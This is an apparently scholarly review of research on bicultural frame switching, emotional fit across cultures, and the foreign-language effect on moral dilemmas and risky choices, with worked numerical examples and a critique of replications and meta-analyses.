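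Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think Hong Kong has probably changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6 to 8.1 percent, and in one of the experiments people under 40 reported more Western than Chinese influence. But this explanation doesn't account for why Wang and colleagues' students, who lived in the same changed city, shifted more than the students of 1997 had.

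A simpler possibility is that the 1997 result was a fluke. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales consider this unlikely because later studies found similar effects, but those studies are weak evidence if researchers who found no effect never published. According to Wang and colleagues, the original sample was only 75 students. If that is right, about 25 students saw each set of pictures, and chance would produce a gap of 0.94 between two such groups roughly one time in five. The preregistered experiments deserve the most weight, and they make it doubtful that pictures can reliably switch the thinking of people in Hong Kong. They leave open whether a stronger cue could, and a conversation in another language is surely a stronger cue than a few minutes of looking at pictures.

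### Language as the cue

Psychologists had used language in this way long before the fish experiment. In the 1960s Susan Ervin-Tripp asked Japanese women living in the United States to complete the same sentences in Japanese and in English, and their endings often differed. In 2006 Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and her colleagues reported that Spanish-English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness when they took a personality questionnaire in English than in Spanish, matching the differences between Americans and Mexicans. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* describes a survey of managers in Hong Kong who put more weight on achievement and pleasure, and less on conformity and tradition, when they answered in English. Their English answers were closer to those of American managers.

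Such results are hard to interpret because two versions of a questionnaire are never perfectly equivalent. Suppose a question about sociability is easier to agree with in English than in Spanish. Americans will then score higher than Mexicans, and bilinguals will score higher in English than in Spanish, although nobody's personality has changed. A flawed translation can therefore move bilinguals' answers towards those of people who speak only one of the languages, so this movement alone doesn't show a change in personality.

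Cultural cues can also affect how bilinguals use language, and this effect is harder to explain by translation. *Effect of culture relatedness on affective neural responses to words* describes an experiment in which Mandarin-English bilinguals in the United States saw either Chinese or American icons. Those who saw the Chinese icons spoke English more slowly and less fluently, even when they later told a story about pictures unrelated to either culture. This would be expected if memory ties a language to the culture in which a person learned it, but it doesn't show that people feel different emotions in the two languages.

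### A diary study and a story told twice

Perunovic, Heller and Rafaeli (2007), in *Within-Person Changes in the Structure of Emotion*, studied frame switching in everyday emotional life by asking East Asian Canadians to keep a diary of their feelings. They examined how each person's positive and negative feelings were related. When participants identified with a Western culture or had recently spoken a non-Asian language, the two were inversely associated. When they identified with an Asian culture or had recently spoken an Asian language, the association disappeared.

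Suppose, for example, that a woman in Toronto rates her positive and negative feelings from 1 to 5 on ten occasions, five after speaking English and five after speaking Cantonese. The entries here are in order of how good she felt.

| Entry | Positive (after English) | Negative (after English) | Positive (after Cantonese) | Negative (after Cantonese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
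| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

All four columns average 3, so on average she is no happier or sadder in one language than in the other. After she speaks English, her bad feelings mostly fall as her good ones rise, with a correlation of -0.9 on a scale from -1 to 1. After she speaks Cantonese, the correlation is 0, so how good she feels doesn't predict how bad she feels. In the fourth Cantonese entry she feels a lot of both, as someone might at a farewell dinner, and in the second she feels little of either.

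The Canadian participants' diaries matched a known difference between populations. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) asked people in the United States and China to report their feelings repeatedly, and found that positive and negative feelings were more strongly opposed in Americans. Psychologists often attribute this to dialectical thinking, a readiness to accept contradiction and change that they regard as more common in East Asia. Sims and colleagues instead attribute it to what people want to feel. They argue that Americans try harder to maximize positive feelings and minimize negative ones, and so have fewer mixed emotions.

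The dialectical explanation also fits poorly with a side result in Wang and colleagues' study. Students in mainland China described themselves as more changeable and contradictory after seeing American pictures than after seeing Chinese ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The questionnaire was unreliable, so this result may mean little. But if a Western cue can make people see themselves as more contradictory, it is unclear why speaking English should make their feelings less mixed.

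A bigger limitation of the diary study is that Perunovic and colleagues could not control who spoke which language when. A Chinese Canadian may speak Cantonese mainly with parents and grandparents and English mainly at work. Family visits may bring more mixed feelings than office meetings in any language, in which case the language would only indicate whom the person had been with. The diaries also provide more information about how feelings combine than about which emotions people have. Someone could move from opposed to mixed feelings without becoming more prone to shame or less prone to anger.

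Alexia Panayiotou told Greek-English bilinguals the same story in both languages, which avoided comparing emotions felt in different company. According to *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, they reported concern for the main character when they heard the story in Greek and indifference when they heard it in English.

This is closer to a change of repertoire, but it has at least two other explanations. The story may have had less force in English for people who learned English later. Listeners may also have pictured a different person in each language. Someone who hears a story in Greek will probably imagine a Greek character with Greek relatives and obligations, and the emotion would then differ because the imagined situation did. A bicultural person might react to an English story about a man in Athens in the same way as to the story in Greek.

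Display rules may also have played a part. The listeners may have felt the same concern in both languages but expressed it more freely in Greek.

### How to measure fit with a culture's emotions

A more systematic approach measures how closely a person's emotions match those typical of a culture. In *My Emotions Belong Here and There*, De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2020) call this match emotional fit. They explain that pride, anger and other emotions which assert a person's independence tend to be more frequent and intense in European American middle-class settings. Closeness, shame and indebtedness, which bind people together, are more prominent in places such as Japan.

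To measure emotional fit, researchers ask people to describe a recent situation of a given kind, such as an occasion at work when they felt good about themselves, and to rate how intensely they felt each of 20 emotions on a seven-point scale. The researchers average the ratings of a group, such as Koreans in Korea who described the same kind of situation, and correlate each person's ratings with that average. When they measure a Korean's fit with the Korean average, they leave out that person's own ratings so that the person isn't partly compared with themselves. Finally, they apply a standard transformation that stretches the top of the scale, so scores can exceed 1.

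Suppose a study measures just three emotions, and Koreans who have been criticized at work give average ratings of 6 for shame, 3 for anger and 2 for closeness. A Korean American who answers 5, 2 and 1 fits this pattern perfectly, even though every rating is a point lower, because the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. One who answers 3 for shame, 6 for anger and 2 for closeness has a fit of about zero. Fit therefore depends on which emotions stand out, not on how strong they are overall. It is well suited to studying repertoires because it would not change if all emotions were uniformly weaker in a language learned later.

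Much of the score reflects emotional patterns that the two cultures share. People in both Korea and the United States feel more pride than shame after a success, and this agreement alone gives everyone a moderate score. Koreans in Korea had an average fit of 1.05 with the Korean pattern, and European Americans, who had probably never lived there, averaged 0.63. These scores correspond to correlations of about 0.78 and 0.56. Korean Americans averaged 0.74, which was not reliably different from the European Americans' average.

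Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025), in *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, found that this overlap was serious when they compared 100 Dutch-speaking Belgians with 101 people who had recently moved from Turkey to Belgium. People's fit with the Belgian pattern correlated with their fit with the Turkish one at 0.76 to 0.99, depending on the situation, so people who matched one culture usually matched the other. A person who fitted well in one kind of situation also didn't necessarily fit well in another, and the index of reliability was only 0.15 to 0.25.

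The same researchers found clearer cultural differences in how participants talked. They transcribed interviews about the emotional events, machine-translated them into English and counted words in 64 categories, such as pronouns and words about social life. In all four kinds of situation, each group's word use was closer to its own culture's average than to the other's. But Turkish migrants whose emotions in unpleasant situations were closer to the Belgian pattern tended to talk about those situations in a less Belgian way. People can evidently report the emotions typical of a culture without focusing on the same aspects of an event as others in that culture.

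Another weakness of the method is that researchers remove emotion words that the groups seem to understand differently. De Leersnyder and colleagues dropped "resigned", for example, because some Turkish Belgians connected it with *kismet*, roughly the acceptance of one's destiny, which they regarded as good. Keeping the word would have meant comparing ratings of two different ideas. But dropping such words also discards concepts that do not translate well, which are among the most likely to belong to a separate emotion repertoire.

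### Home, work and friends

De Leersnyder and colleagues used the method to test whether immigrants' emotions change with their surroundings. They compared the emotions of 49 Korean Americans and 144 Turkish Belgians in situations at home or with family, where the researchers expected the culture of origin to dominate, with their emotions at work or school. Both minorities fitted the pattern of their culture of origin about as well as that of the country where they lived. The Koreans, Turks, Belgians and European Americans all fitted their own culture's pattern better than the other culture's.

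Matching two patterns equally well does not show that someone switches between them. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* distinguishes the lasting ability to fit two cultures from the adjustments a person makes as the setting changes, and likens only the adjustments to frame switching. A person might instead have one blended repertoire, between the two cultures, that does not change with the setting. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people immersed in two cultures from an early age explained behaviour the same way whichever cue they saw, while those who had met their second culture later shifted with the cue. The researchers who ran it suggested that early mixing produces a single hybrid outlook.

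The evidence that setting makes a difference is weak. At home, Korean Americans had an average fit of 0.76 with the Korean pattern and 0.66 with the European American one. Chance would produce a gap this large between 6 and 7 times in 100, which misses the usual statistical threshold of 5 in 100. At work, their fit with the two patterns was almost identical.

In Belgium, the overall test showed no reliable effect of setting. When the researchers analysed the generations separately, Turkish migrants leaned towards the Turkish pattern at home, again just short of statistical significance, and their children's generation leaned towards the Belgian pattern at work. Both leanings were in the expected direction, and De Leersnyder and colleagues call their evidence tentative. But because the overall test found no reliable effect, the leanings could easily be chance results of dividing the sample.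 Home and work also present people with different problems, although the researchers allowed for this by comparing everyone with the typical pattern for the same kind of setting.

Friendship predicted emotional fit better than setting did. Turkish Belgians' emotions were closer to the Turkish pattern if they spoke more Turkish with their friends or said they had many Turkish friends. Neither years spent in Turkey nor the wish to preserve Turkish values and traditions made a detectable difference. Speaking Turkish with a partner, siblings or colleagues did not predict fit either, which suggests that speaking the language was not itself the cause. De Leersnyder and colleagues treat Turkish conversation among friends mainly as a sign that the friends are Turkish. Among Korean Americans, having Korean friends was associated with closer fit only in unpleasant situations, which people may discuss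 mainly with those they trust.

These friendships may maintain a repertoire through repeated conversations about what happened and how one ought to feel about it. People may also choose friends who already react as they do, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. Larger studies have found a similar connection with the culture of the new country. *Tuning in emotionally*, based on 2,543 pupils in Belgian high schools, describes how minority pupils' emotions come to fit the majority pattern more closely as their exposure to the majority culture increases. These findings concern how people acquire and keep a repertoire over years, not whether a change of language switches it within minutes.

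### Random assignment to a language

Zhou, Dewaele and colleagues (2021), in *The role of language and cultural engagement in emotional fit with culture*, tested the effect of language by randomly assigning 178 Chinese-English bilinguals to describe emotional situations and rate their feelings in either Chinese or English. They compared the answers with those of monolinguals in Britain and China. If bilinguals' emotional patterns change with the language they use, their answers should fit the British pattern better in English and the Chinese pattern better in Chinese.

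That did not happen. The monolinguals fitted their own culture's pattern best, while the bilinguals fitted both about equally well. Language did matter for bilinguals with little exposure to English-speaking settings, but its only effect was to reduce their fit when they answered in English. The reduction was smaller among those with better interactions with Westerners.

This reduction may have occurred because the participants were less sure which English word matched which experience. A learner who knows "resentful" and "frustrated" only from a dictionary might rate them almost at random, which would lower the fit with any pattern. Weaker feeling in English cannot by itself explain the reduction, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves fit unchanged. Zhou and colleagues suggest that good interactions help people rebuild their emotion concepts in the language they learned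 later. This agrees with the theory of constructed emotion, since a person who has quarrelled and made up with English-speaking friends has experiences in English to draw on.

The study provides better evidence about the effect of language than the diaries do, because participants were randomly assigned a language. If anything, the method should have made switching easier to find, because the language of a question could have changed which events people remembered. A question in English may remind a Chinese student of something that happened in London, and a question in Chinese of something in Shanghai. The measure did detect differences between monolinguals in the two countries, but it may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small shift within bilinguals, since the patterns of two cultures can overlap considerably. All the bilinguals had grown up in China and spent most of their lives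 there, so the result may not hold for people with equally strong ties to two cultures.

In *Do international students learn foreign preferences?*, Clist and Hong (2023), the same Hong who led the fish experiment, found a similar result for preferences. They randomly assigned Chinese students in Britain to take a survey in Mandarin or English, with 19 questions on matters such as trust, patience and cheating. They also surveyed students in Beijing in Mandarin and other students in Britain in English. Changing the language moved the answers of the Chinese students in Britain by 0.40 standard deviations on average, about as much as the difference between the Beijing students and the other students in Britain. The Chinese students in Britain hardly differed from the Beijing students when they answered in Mandarin, but resembled neither group when they answered in English.

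Clist and Hong conclude that English weakened the influence of a Chinese outlook on these students without adding a British one. On average the students had lived in Britain for little more than a year, so they would have had no well-developed British outlook to activate. Faulty translation is a less likely explanation here than in the personality studies, since it should have moved the Chinese students' English answers towards those of the British students. The survey shows that language can have a large effect without causing a switch to another culture's pattern, although it did not measure emotion. A researcher who compared only the students' English and Mandarin answers might have mistaken this effect for cultural frame switching.

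Brain recordings also show an effect of language that falls short of a cultural switch. Lancaster University's *New study by Lancaster psychology researchers reveals how culture shapes emotional responses* summarises an EEG experiment in which participants judged emotional and neutral words, some linked to Chinese or British culture. Positive words drew stronger early brain responses than neutral ones in English, while a word's cultural associations had more influence in Mandarin, the participants' native language. Participants therefore responded to different aspects of the words' meaning in each language, but this does not show whether they would feel a different emotion in the same situation.

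Of the studies that measured emotion in bicultural people's own lives, only the one by Zhou and colleagues separates language from the circumstances in which people use it, and it found no switch in emotions between languages. The diary study is the best evidence for a switch, but it can't separate the effect of language from that of the people participants were with. The findings on friendship and exposure are more consistent, although they too are only associations. The evidence so far makes it more likely that people acquire a second emotion repertoire through relationships in another culture than that changing language is enough to evoke one. Some doubt remains because Panayiotou's listeners reacted differently to the same story when they heard it in a different language.

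A stronger test would vary the language and the situation independently. Researchers could ask Korean Americans with close friends in both communities to describe family quarrels and office quarrels, with half the descriptions of each kind in Korean and half in English. If language causes the shift in emotions, people should report more typically American emotions in family quarrels when they answer in English. They should report typically Korean emotions in either language if the setting causes the shift instead.

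## The footbridge dilemma in a foreign language

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. You are standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. If you push him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley and the five will live. Most people refuse to push him. In the switch version, you can turn the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one man. Most people are willing to do that, although the number of deaths is the same.

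Philosophers call a judgment utilitarian if it depends on the outcome (five deaths are worse than one) and deontological if it depends on a rule or duty (do not kill). The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues proposed that people usually follow the rule in the footbridge dilemma because the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, which only slower, deliberate thought can overcome. If words have less emotional resonance in an LX, that reaction should be weaker and people should be more willing to push. But using a foreign language is also tiring, and tired people might deliberate less, so there was also some reason to expect them to be less willing to push.

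### The experiments of 2014

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, randomly assigned 317 people to read the footbridge dilemma in their L1 or in an LX they had begun learning at 14 on average. Twenty percent of those who read it in their L1 were willing to push the man, compared with 33 percent of those who read it in their LX. In a second experiment, with 725 students, the figures were 18 and 44 percent.

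| Experiment | Group | Would push, L1 | Would push, LX |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 Korean speakers, LX English | 0% | 7.5% |
| First | 112 English speakers, LX Spanish | 28% | 44% |
| First | 107 English speakers, LX French | 20% | 33% |
| First | 18 Spanish or English speakers, LX Hebrew | 10% | 75% |
| Second | 328 English speakers, LX Spanish | 18% | 40% |
| Second | 397 Spanish speakers, LX English | 19% | 47% |

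The Hebrew group is too small to draw much from, and without it the first experiment's figures are 21 and 31 percent. The second experiment is more informative because each language was the L1 for some students and the LX for others. Both groups pushed more in whichever language was foreign to them. If Spanish simply brought to mind a culture that puts the group before the individual, both should have pushed more in Spanish.

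The same 725 students also answered the switch version, where language made no difference. In their L1, 81 percent would pull the switch, compared with 80 percent in their LX. This is good evidence that guessing alone doesn't explain the footbridge result. People who can't follow a text may answer at random, which moves any figure towards 50 percent. For guessing alone to raise the footbridge figure from 18 to 44 percent, about four in five LX readers would have had to guess, and the switch figure would then have fallen to about 56 percent.

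In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom answered in the same language, and classmates may share moral views. The statistical tests treated the 725 students as independent, so they overstated the certainty of the result. Still, a few unusual classes would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than 20 points in both groups.

### Medicines, jobs and coin tosses

The idea that people choose differently in an LX came from research on money and risk. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, used a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 600,000 people if nobody treats them. Participants choose between two medicines, and some of them read the options in terms of lives saved:

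- Medicine A will save 200,000 people.
- Medicine B has a 33.3 percent chance of saving everyone and a 66.6 percent chance of saving nobody.

The others read the same options in terms of deaths:

- With Medicine A, 400,000 people will die.
- With Medicine B, there is a 33.3 percent chance that nobody dies and a 66.6 percent chance that all 600,000 do.

The wording usually affects people's choices, even though Medicine A has the same result in both versions. Psychologists call this the framing effect. Among American students who read the problem in English, 77 percent chose Medicine A when told how many people it would save, but only 47 percent when told how many would die. The gap disappeared among those who read it in Japanese, which they had started to learn at about 17. Keysar and his co-workers found the same pattern in Korean speakers using English and English speakers using French,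 with a version of the problem about jobs.

Random answers would also close the gap, so the researchers ran a control experiment in Spanish with 84 English speakers. Between 71 and 75 percent chose the safe option, whichever wording they saw. When the safe option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a 66.6 percent chance of saving all of them, 14 percent chose the safe option, which shows that the students had read the problem.

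Keysar and colleagues also offered people bets. Korean students accepted 67 percent of imaginary bets in English and 57 percent in Korean. In Chicago, 54 students received 15 dollars and could risk one dollar at a time on a coin toss, with an even chance of losing it or ending up with 2.50. They took 71 percent of these bets in Spanish and 54 percent in English. The researchers think people feared losing less in the foreign language and so made better decisions, because a person who takes all the bets should come out ahead. However, every bet in both experiments favoured the player, so someone who had merely become more reckless would have seemed to decide just as well. Only unfavourable bets could have distinguished recklessness from better judgement. A general habit of saying yes in a foreign language is a less likely explanation, since the Koreans accepted more of the large bets in English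 but not more of the small ones.

### Less emotion, weaker norms, slower thought or poorer comprehension

Costa and colleagues favoured the explanation that a foreign language evokes weaker emotion. This fits the skin and pupil studies. It also fits the difference between the footbridge and switch dilemmas, but that difference is weak evidence, because so many people would pull the switch in their L1 that the share had little room to rise.

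Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested this explanation by asking people how they felt. In one study, 152 Chinese students read the dilemmas in Chinese or English and rated how upset, worried and sad each had made them. In Chinese, 9.7 percent approved of pushing the man, compared with 22.2 percent in English. For the switch dilemma, the figures were 56.5 and 56.7 percent, so the language made no difference even though approval had plenty of room to rise.

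Distress was lower in English than in Chinese, at 4.88 against 5.38 on a seven-point scale. But it was lower by about the same amount for both dilemmas, and the switch dilemma was more distressing than the footbridge. If English made people readier to push by upsetting them less, the least upset people should have been the most willing. The researchers tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. English raised ratings of how permissible it was to push by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, but the part that passed through distress was somewhere between -0.09 and 0.11, which is close to zero.

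This result weakens the emotional explanation but doesn't rule it out. The students rated their distress after they had judged the action, when the feeling that influenced them may have passed. Ratings can also miss a weaker bodily response, as they did when Spanish speakers read alarming English sentences aloud. But weaker feeling can't explain the moral choices people made in regional languages such as Venetian, which are learned in infancy alongside Italian. In work by Miozzo and his co-workers that Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) describe in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, people reacted as emotionally to a regional language as to Italian, yet still made more utilitarian choices in it.

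Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that social and moral rules come to mind less easily in an LX. Children learn rules mostly as prohibitions, from parents who say "No!" or "Don't throw that", and these scenes are easier to recall in the language in which they happened. People know a rule against pushing others but none against moving switches, which would explain why the language affects only the footbridge dilemma.

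They arrived at this idea partly to explain the results of another of their studies, in which 72 German speakers judged two more dilemmas. They wanted to know whether the effect depends on how emotional a dilemma is. In the less emotional one, a person short of money finds a rich man's wallet and considers keeping the cash. In the more emotional one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a parent must smother a crying baby or the soldiers will find and kill them all. English made people more tolerant of keeping the money. This looks more like a weaker commitment to the rule against stealing than a concern for the greater good, since only the finder benefits. The researchers found no reliable effect in the baby dilemma, and suggested that the rule against killing mattered less there because the baby would die anyway.

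The ratings give little support to that contrast. English raised them by 0.52 points for the wallet and 0.45 for the baby, and the study found no reliable evidence that the effect differed between any of the dilemmas. Studies of everyday wrongs support the idea better. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), an overview of the field, describes studies in which people judged jumping a queue or cleaning a toilet with the national flag less wrong in an LX. In another study, they found malicious or selfish lies more acceptable in an LX but white lies less acceptable. Weaker norms can explain both changes, because politeness often calls for a white lie. General leniency in a foreign language should have made both kinds of lie more acceptable. However, the same pattern would also appear if unsure readers kept to the middle of the scale.

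Another possibility is that the effort of reading an LX makes people think more carefully. Costa and his co-workers gave some of their students three puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and 60 percent solved at least one in the LX, compared with 47 percent in the L1. Hu and his co-workers cite other studies that found no such advantage. In their second study, English speakers took 32 seconds to decide on a dilemma in Spanish and 20 in English, but their choices were no different. There is also little sign that careful thought changes these judgments much. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments that either encouraged people to deliberate or made it harder, for instance by hurrying them. In published studies, deliberation made judgments more utilitarian by only 0.08 standard deviations. In unpublished studies, the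 estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

Poor comprehension is the hardest explanation to exclude. Most researchers check for it. Geipel and her colleagues, for example, included a question about whether to catch a train or a bus, and Italian students answered it equally well in their L1 and their LX. Costa's team dropped 41 people who had misunderstood the footbridge story. Such checks catch people who misunderstand the events, but someone can know who dies and who lives and still miss how shocking the English words are meant to be. Costa's less proficient students also shifted by 32 percentage points and the more proficient by 20, which may point to poor comprehension. Weaker emotion would predict this difference too, since people who know a language well have usually used it more in emotional situations.

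### Separating outcomes, rules and reluctance to act

A yes-or-no answer to the footbridge dilemma reveals little about a person's reasons. Someone may push the man because saving five lives matters more to them in English, because the rule against killing matters less, or just because they dislike doing nothing. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?*, explain two methods that psychologists use to separate these motives, both of which involve changing the dilemma.

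The more detailed method is the CNI model, whose name stands for consequences, norms and inaction. It requires four versions of each dilemma. In a simplified example, a police officer could:

- torture a suspect to find kidnapped children before they die;
- torture a suspect to recover stolen money;
- stop a colleague from torturing a suspect to recover stolen money;
- stop a colleague from torturing a suspect to find the children in time.

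A person who cares only about outcomes will torture for the children but not for money, and will stop the colleague only when money is at stake. A person who cares only about the rule against torture will never torture and will always stop the colleague. A person who prefers to do nothing will say no every time.

In the model, each answer results from up to three steps. With probability C, the person decides by the outcome. If not, they decide by the rule with probability N. If they use neither, they choose inaction with probability I, and otherwise they act.

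Suppose 100 people answer in their L1. Twenty follow the outcome, so C is 0.2. Of the other 80, 60 follow the rule, so N is 0.75. The last 20 follow neither and split evenly between acting and not acting, so I is 0.5. Thirty people would therefore torture the suspect to save the children: the 20 who follow the outcome and 10 of those who follow neither. Now suppose that 40 out of 100 would do so in an LX. If those who follow neither still split evenly, this could happen because more people follow the outcome (30, with 50 following the rule and 20 neither) or because fewer people follow either one (10 the outcome, 30 the rule and 60 neither).

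| Number out of 100 who would | L1 | LX, if outcomes matter more | LX, if outcomes and rules both matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture to save the children | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Torture to recover money | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Stop torture for money | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Stop torture that would save the children | 70 | 60 | 60 |

A standard sacrificial dilemma corresponds only to the top row, where the two explanations predict the same result. Their predictions differ when the torture is only for money. A person who cares more about outcomes has no reason to approve of that, so a rise from 10 to 30 would show that something else had changed.

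The older method, process dissociation, uses just the two versions in which the officer may torture. It measures concern for outcomes by how much more often people refuse when only money is at stake:

U = P(refuse, money) − P(refuse, children)

It measures concern for rules by the share who refuse even to save the children, among those whom the outcome has not decided:

D = P(refuse, children) / (1 − U)

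In the L1 example, U is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, the same as C. D is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, which is higher than N because it also counts the 10 people who refused only because they would rather do nothing. The CNI model can distinguish these people from those who follow the rule because of the two versions in which the officer can stop a colleague.

Several teams have used these methods, and most of their results match the right-hand column. Muda and his co-workers compared Polish speakers reading dilemmas in Polish and English, and found both concerns weaker in English. A study in several other languages had a similar result, as did one that used the CNI model with Polish speakers reading in English, German, Spanish or French. Nadarevic and her co-workers report pooled estimates in which each concern falls by 0.20 to 0.29 standard deviations. *Consequences, Norms, or Willingness to Interfere* (Hennig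 and Hütter, 2021) used an adapted CNI model and found less concern for rules in an LX but no change in concern for outcomes. People may also have been less inclined to do nothing when the dilemma involved them closely.

So there is little evidence that a foreign language makes people care more about saving lives. It seems to weaken their concern for the rule against harm, and often their concern for the outcome as well. But these models can't distinguish guessing from weak concern. If some readers are unsure what a sentence means and tick a box anyway, the models count them among the people who follow neither outcome nor rule, and both C and N drop. Poor comprehension is therefore a more serious alternative explanation here than in Costa's experiments, especially since participants often had to read 20 or more long stories that differed only slightly.

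If both concerns weaken, it is less obvious why people would become more willing to push the man. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) offer an answer in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*. Suppose that in the footbridge dilemma the rule has a strength of 10 and the outcome a strength of 8. If a foreign language reduces both by a quarter, they drop to 7.5 and 6, and the rule's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.5. In the switch dilemma, both start at 8 and drop to 6, so neither gains an advantage. This explains the main pattern, but it assumes that people decide by the difference between the two strengths. If they decide by the ratio, nothing changes, because both strengths fall by the same proportion.

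Their own data don't show the expected pattern either. They asked 103 Chagga speakers in Tanzania to judge a man who saves five people from a wildebeest stampede in a way that kills one villager. Participants rated the man about a point more moral on a ten-point scale when they heard the story in Swahili, which they had picked up informally, than in Chagga. The difference should have been larger when he used the villager as bait than when he only steered the herd towards him, but it was not reliably larger. The sample may have been too small to detect this.

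### Failed replications and the size of the effect

Nadarevic and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with German speakers, and neither showed the overall shift towards utilitarian choices. In the first, 64 people judged eight dilemmas in four versions each. On the footbridge, 17 percent approved of pushing the man in German and 4 percent in English, the reverse of the usual direction. The second was an online study of 505 people, of whom 124 saw the standard versions of four dilemmas. On the footbridge, 19 percent would push the man in German and 24 percent in English. The only detectable difference was in the torture dilemma, where approval was 54 percent in German and 72 percent in English, and it was barely statistically significant. Concern for outcomes was higher in English in the second experiment, which contradicts both the first experiment and the Polish studies.

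With 124 people, the second experiment had a good chance of detecting a footbridge effect as large as the 26-point rise in Costa's classrooms, but it would probably have missed one the size of the 13-point rise in Costa's first experiment. The German results therefore make the larger figure doubtful but leave the smaller one possible.

Hu and colleagues found no effect on choices in two further preregistered studies, of 150 and 121 Americans who answered in English or Spanish. The first included 12 footbridge-type dilemmas, in which someone must harm a person directly. Participants were less sure of their Spanish answers and changed their minds more often, but they were no more utilitarian. In the second study, process dissociation showed no change in concern for either outcomes or rules, and there was no difference in confidence. However, these participants may have been less likely to show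 the effect than Costa's first group. They had started Spanish before the age of seven on average and described themselves as fluent, whereas Costa's group had started at 14 and rated their skills as middling. The second study also contained no footbridge-type dilemmas.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find a small effect. According to Nadarevic and colleagues, Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) estimated it at 0.22 standard deviations for moral dilemmas, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.30. If 20 percent of people would push the man in their L1, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 27 percent in the LX. Geipel and colleagues had estimated 0.52 for the footbridge dilemma from their own three studies. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas. *Beyond Trolleyology*,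 a review of the CNI model, describes a meta-analysis in which the effect appeared only in dilemmas like this one, which involve direct harm, and fell below the usual threshold for a "small" effect. Researchers testing whether a language model behaves like a bilingual should therefore look for a shift of several percentage points, mainly in direct-harm dilemmas.

The meta-analyses disagree about what the effect depends on. Stankovic and colleagues found it to be weaker in people who knew the LX well. Circi and colleagues found that proficiency made no difference but the similarity of the languages did. The effect size was 0.30 for dissimilar pairs such as English and Spanish, and 0.06 for similar ones such as English and German. Similarity could explain the null results from Germany. It would also fit a study in which Swedes shifted in French but not in English or Norwegian, but they also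 read French less well than the other two, so proficiency may have been the cause. However, the German speakers in Geipel's study did become more tolerant of pushing the man when the dilemma was in English. Nadarevic and her co-workers reasonably object that nobody has explained why the similarity of two languages should matter if skill in them doesn't.

The number of dilemmas in each study may explain some of the disagreement. Studies with one or two dilemmas usually find the effect, and those with dozens usually don't. People may stop reacting emotionally after reading many dilemmas, which would leave little emotion for a foreign language to weaken. In one study, Chinese speakers judged 39 dilemmas in Chinese or English, and language had the expected effect only on the footbridge dilemma. The footbridge dilemma, which the literature relies on most, may be unusual.

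Hu and his co-workers suspect publication bias, meaning that studies with a positive result were more likely to be published. They infer this from the growing number of null and even reversed results, and call for analyses that include unpublished work. *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, a systematic review of proficiency and moral choice, excluded articles that had not been peer-reviewed, so it could not correct for the missing studies. Rehren found a gap between published and unpublished studies of deliberation, a closely related field that uses the same dilemmas, which makes the suspicion more plausible. Without a similar comparison for foreign languages, nobody can say how much of the 0.22 effect would remain if unpublished studies were included. There is probably a small effect on the footbridge and similar dilemmas, and the early experiments probably overestimated it.

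### More rational, or less capable?

Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues that using a foreign language makes people less capable of moral thought. Researchers have often presented the effect as good news, because a foreign language seemed to free people from emotional bias. The case for pushing the man is simple arithmetic, one death to save five, and anyone can express it in a few words of school English. It is much harder to explain why one may not use a person as a means of stopping a trolley, even for a good cause. People who lack the words for such a reason may find it harder to hold on to, and so decide by the arithmetic. Dias Costa adds that refusing to push is not an error, so researchers who count utilitarian choices as rational have assumed the answer to a question that philosophers still dispute.

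Both concerns weaken in a foreign language, which supports this view, since better reasoning should not make people care less about outcomes. Kyriakou and others have also reported that language affects how fully people justify their decisions. But the argument is still mostly theoretical. It also has a gap, because people in nearly all these experiments only had to tick a box, not explain their choice. The difficulty of explaining can therefore matter only if it also affects what they notice. Dias Costa thinks it does, but has no experiment that shows it.

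The control experiment with the jobs is the best reply to the claim that people are less capable when they work in a foreign language. Students who worked in Spanish ignored whether jobs were described as "saved" or "lost", as they should have, but noticed when the safe option became a bad one. People who were merely struggling would not have been so selective.

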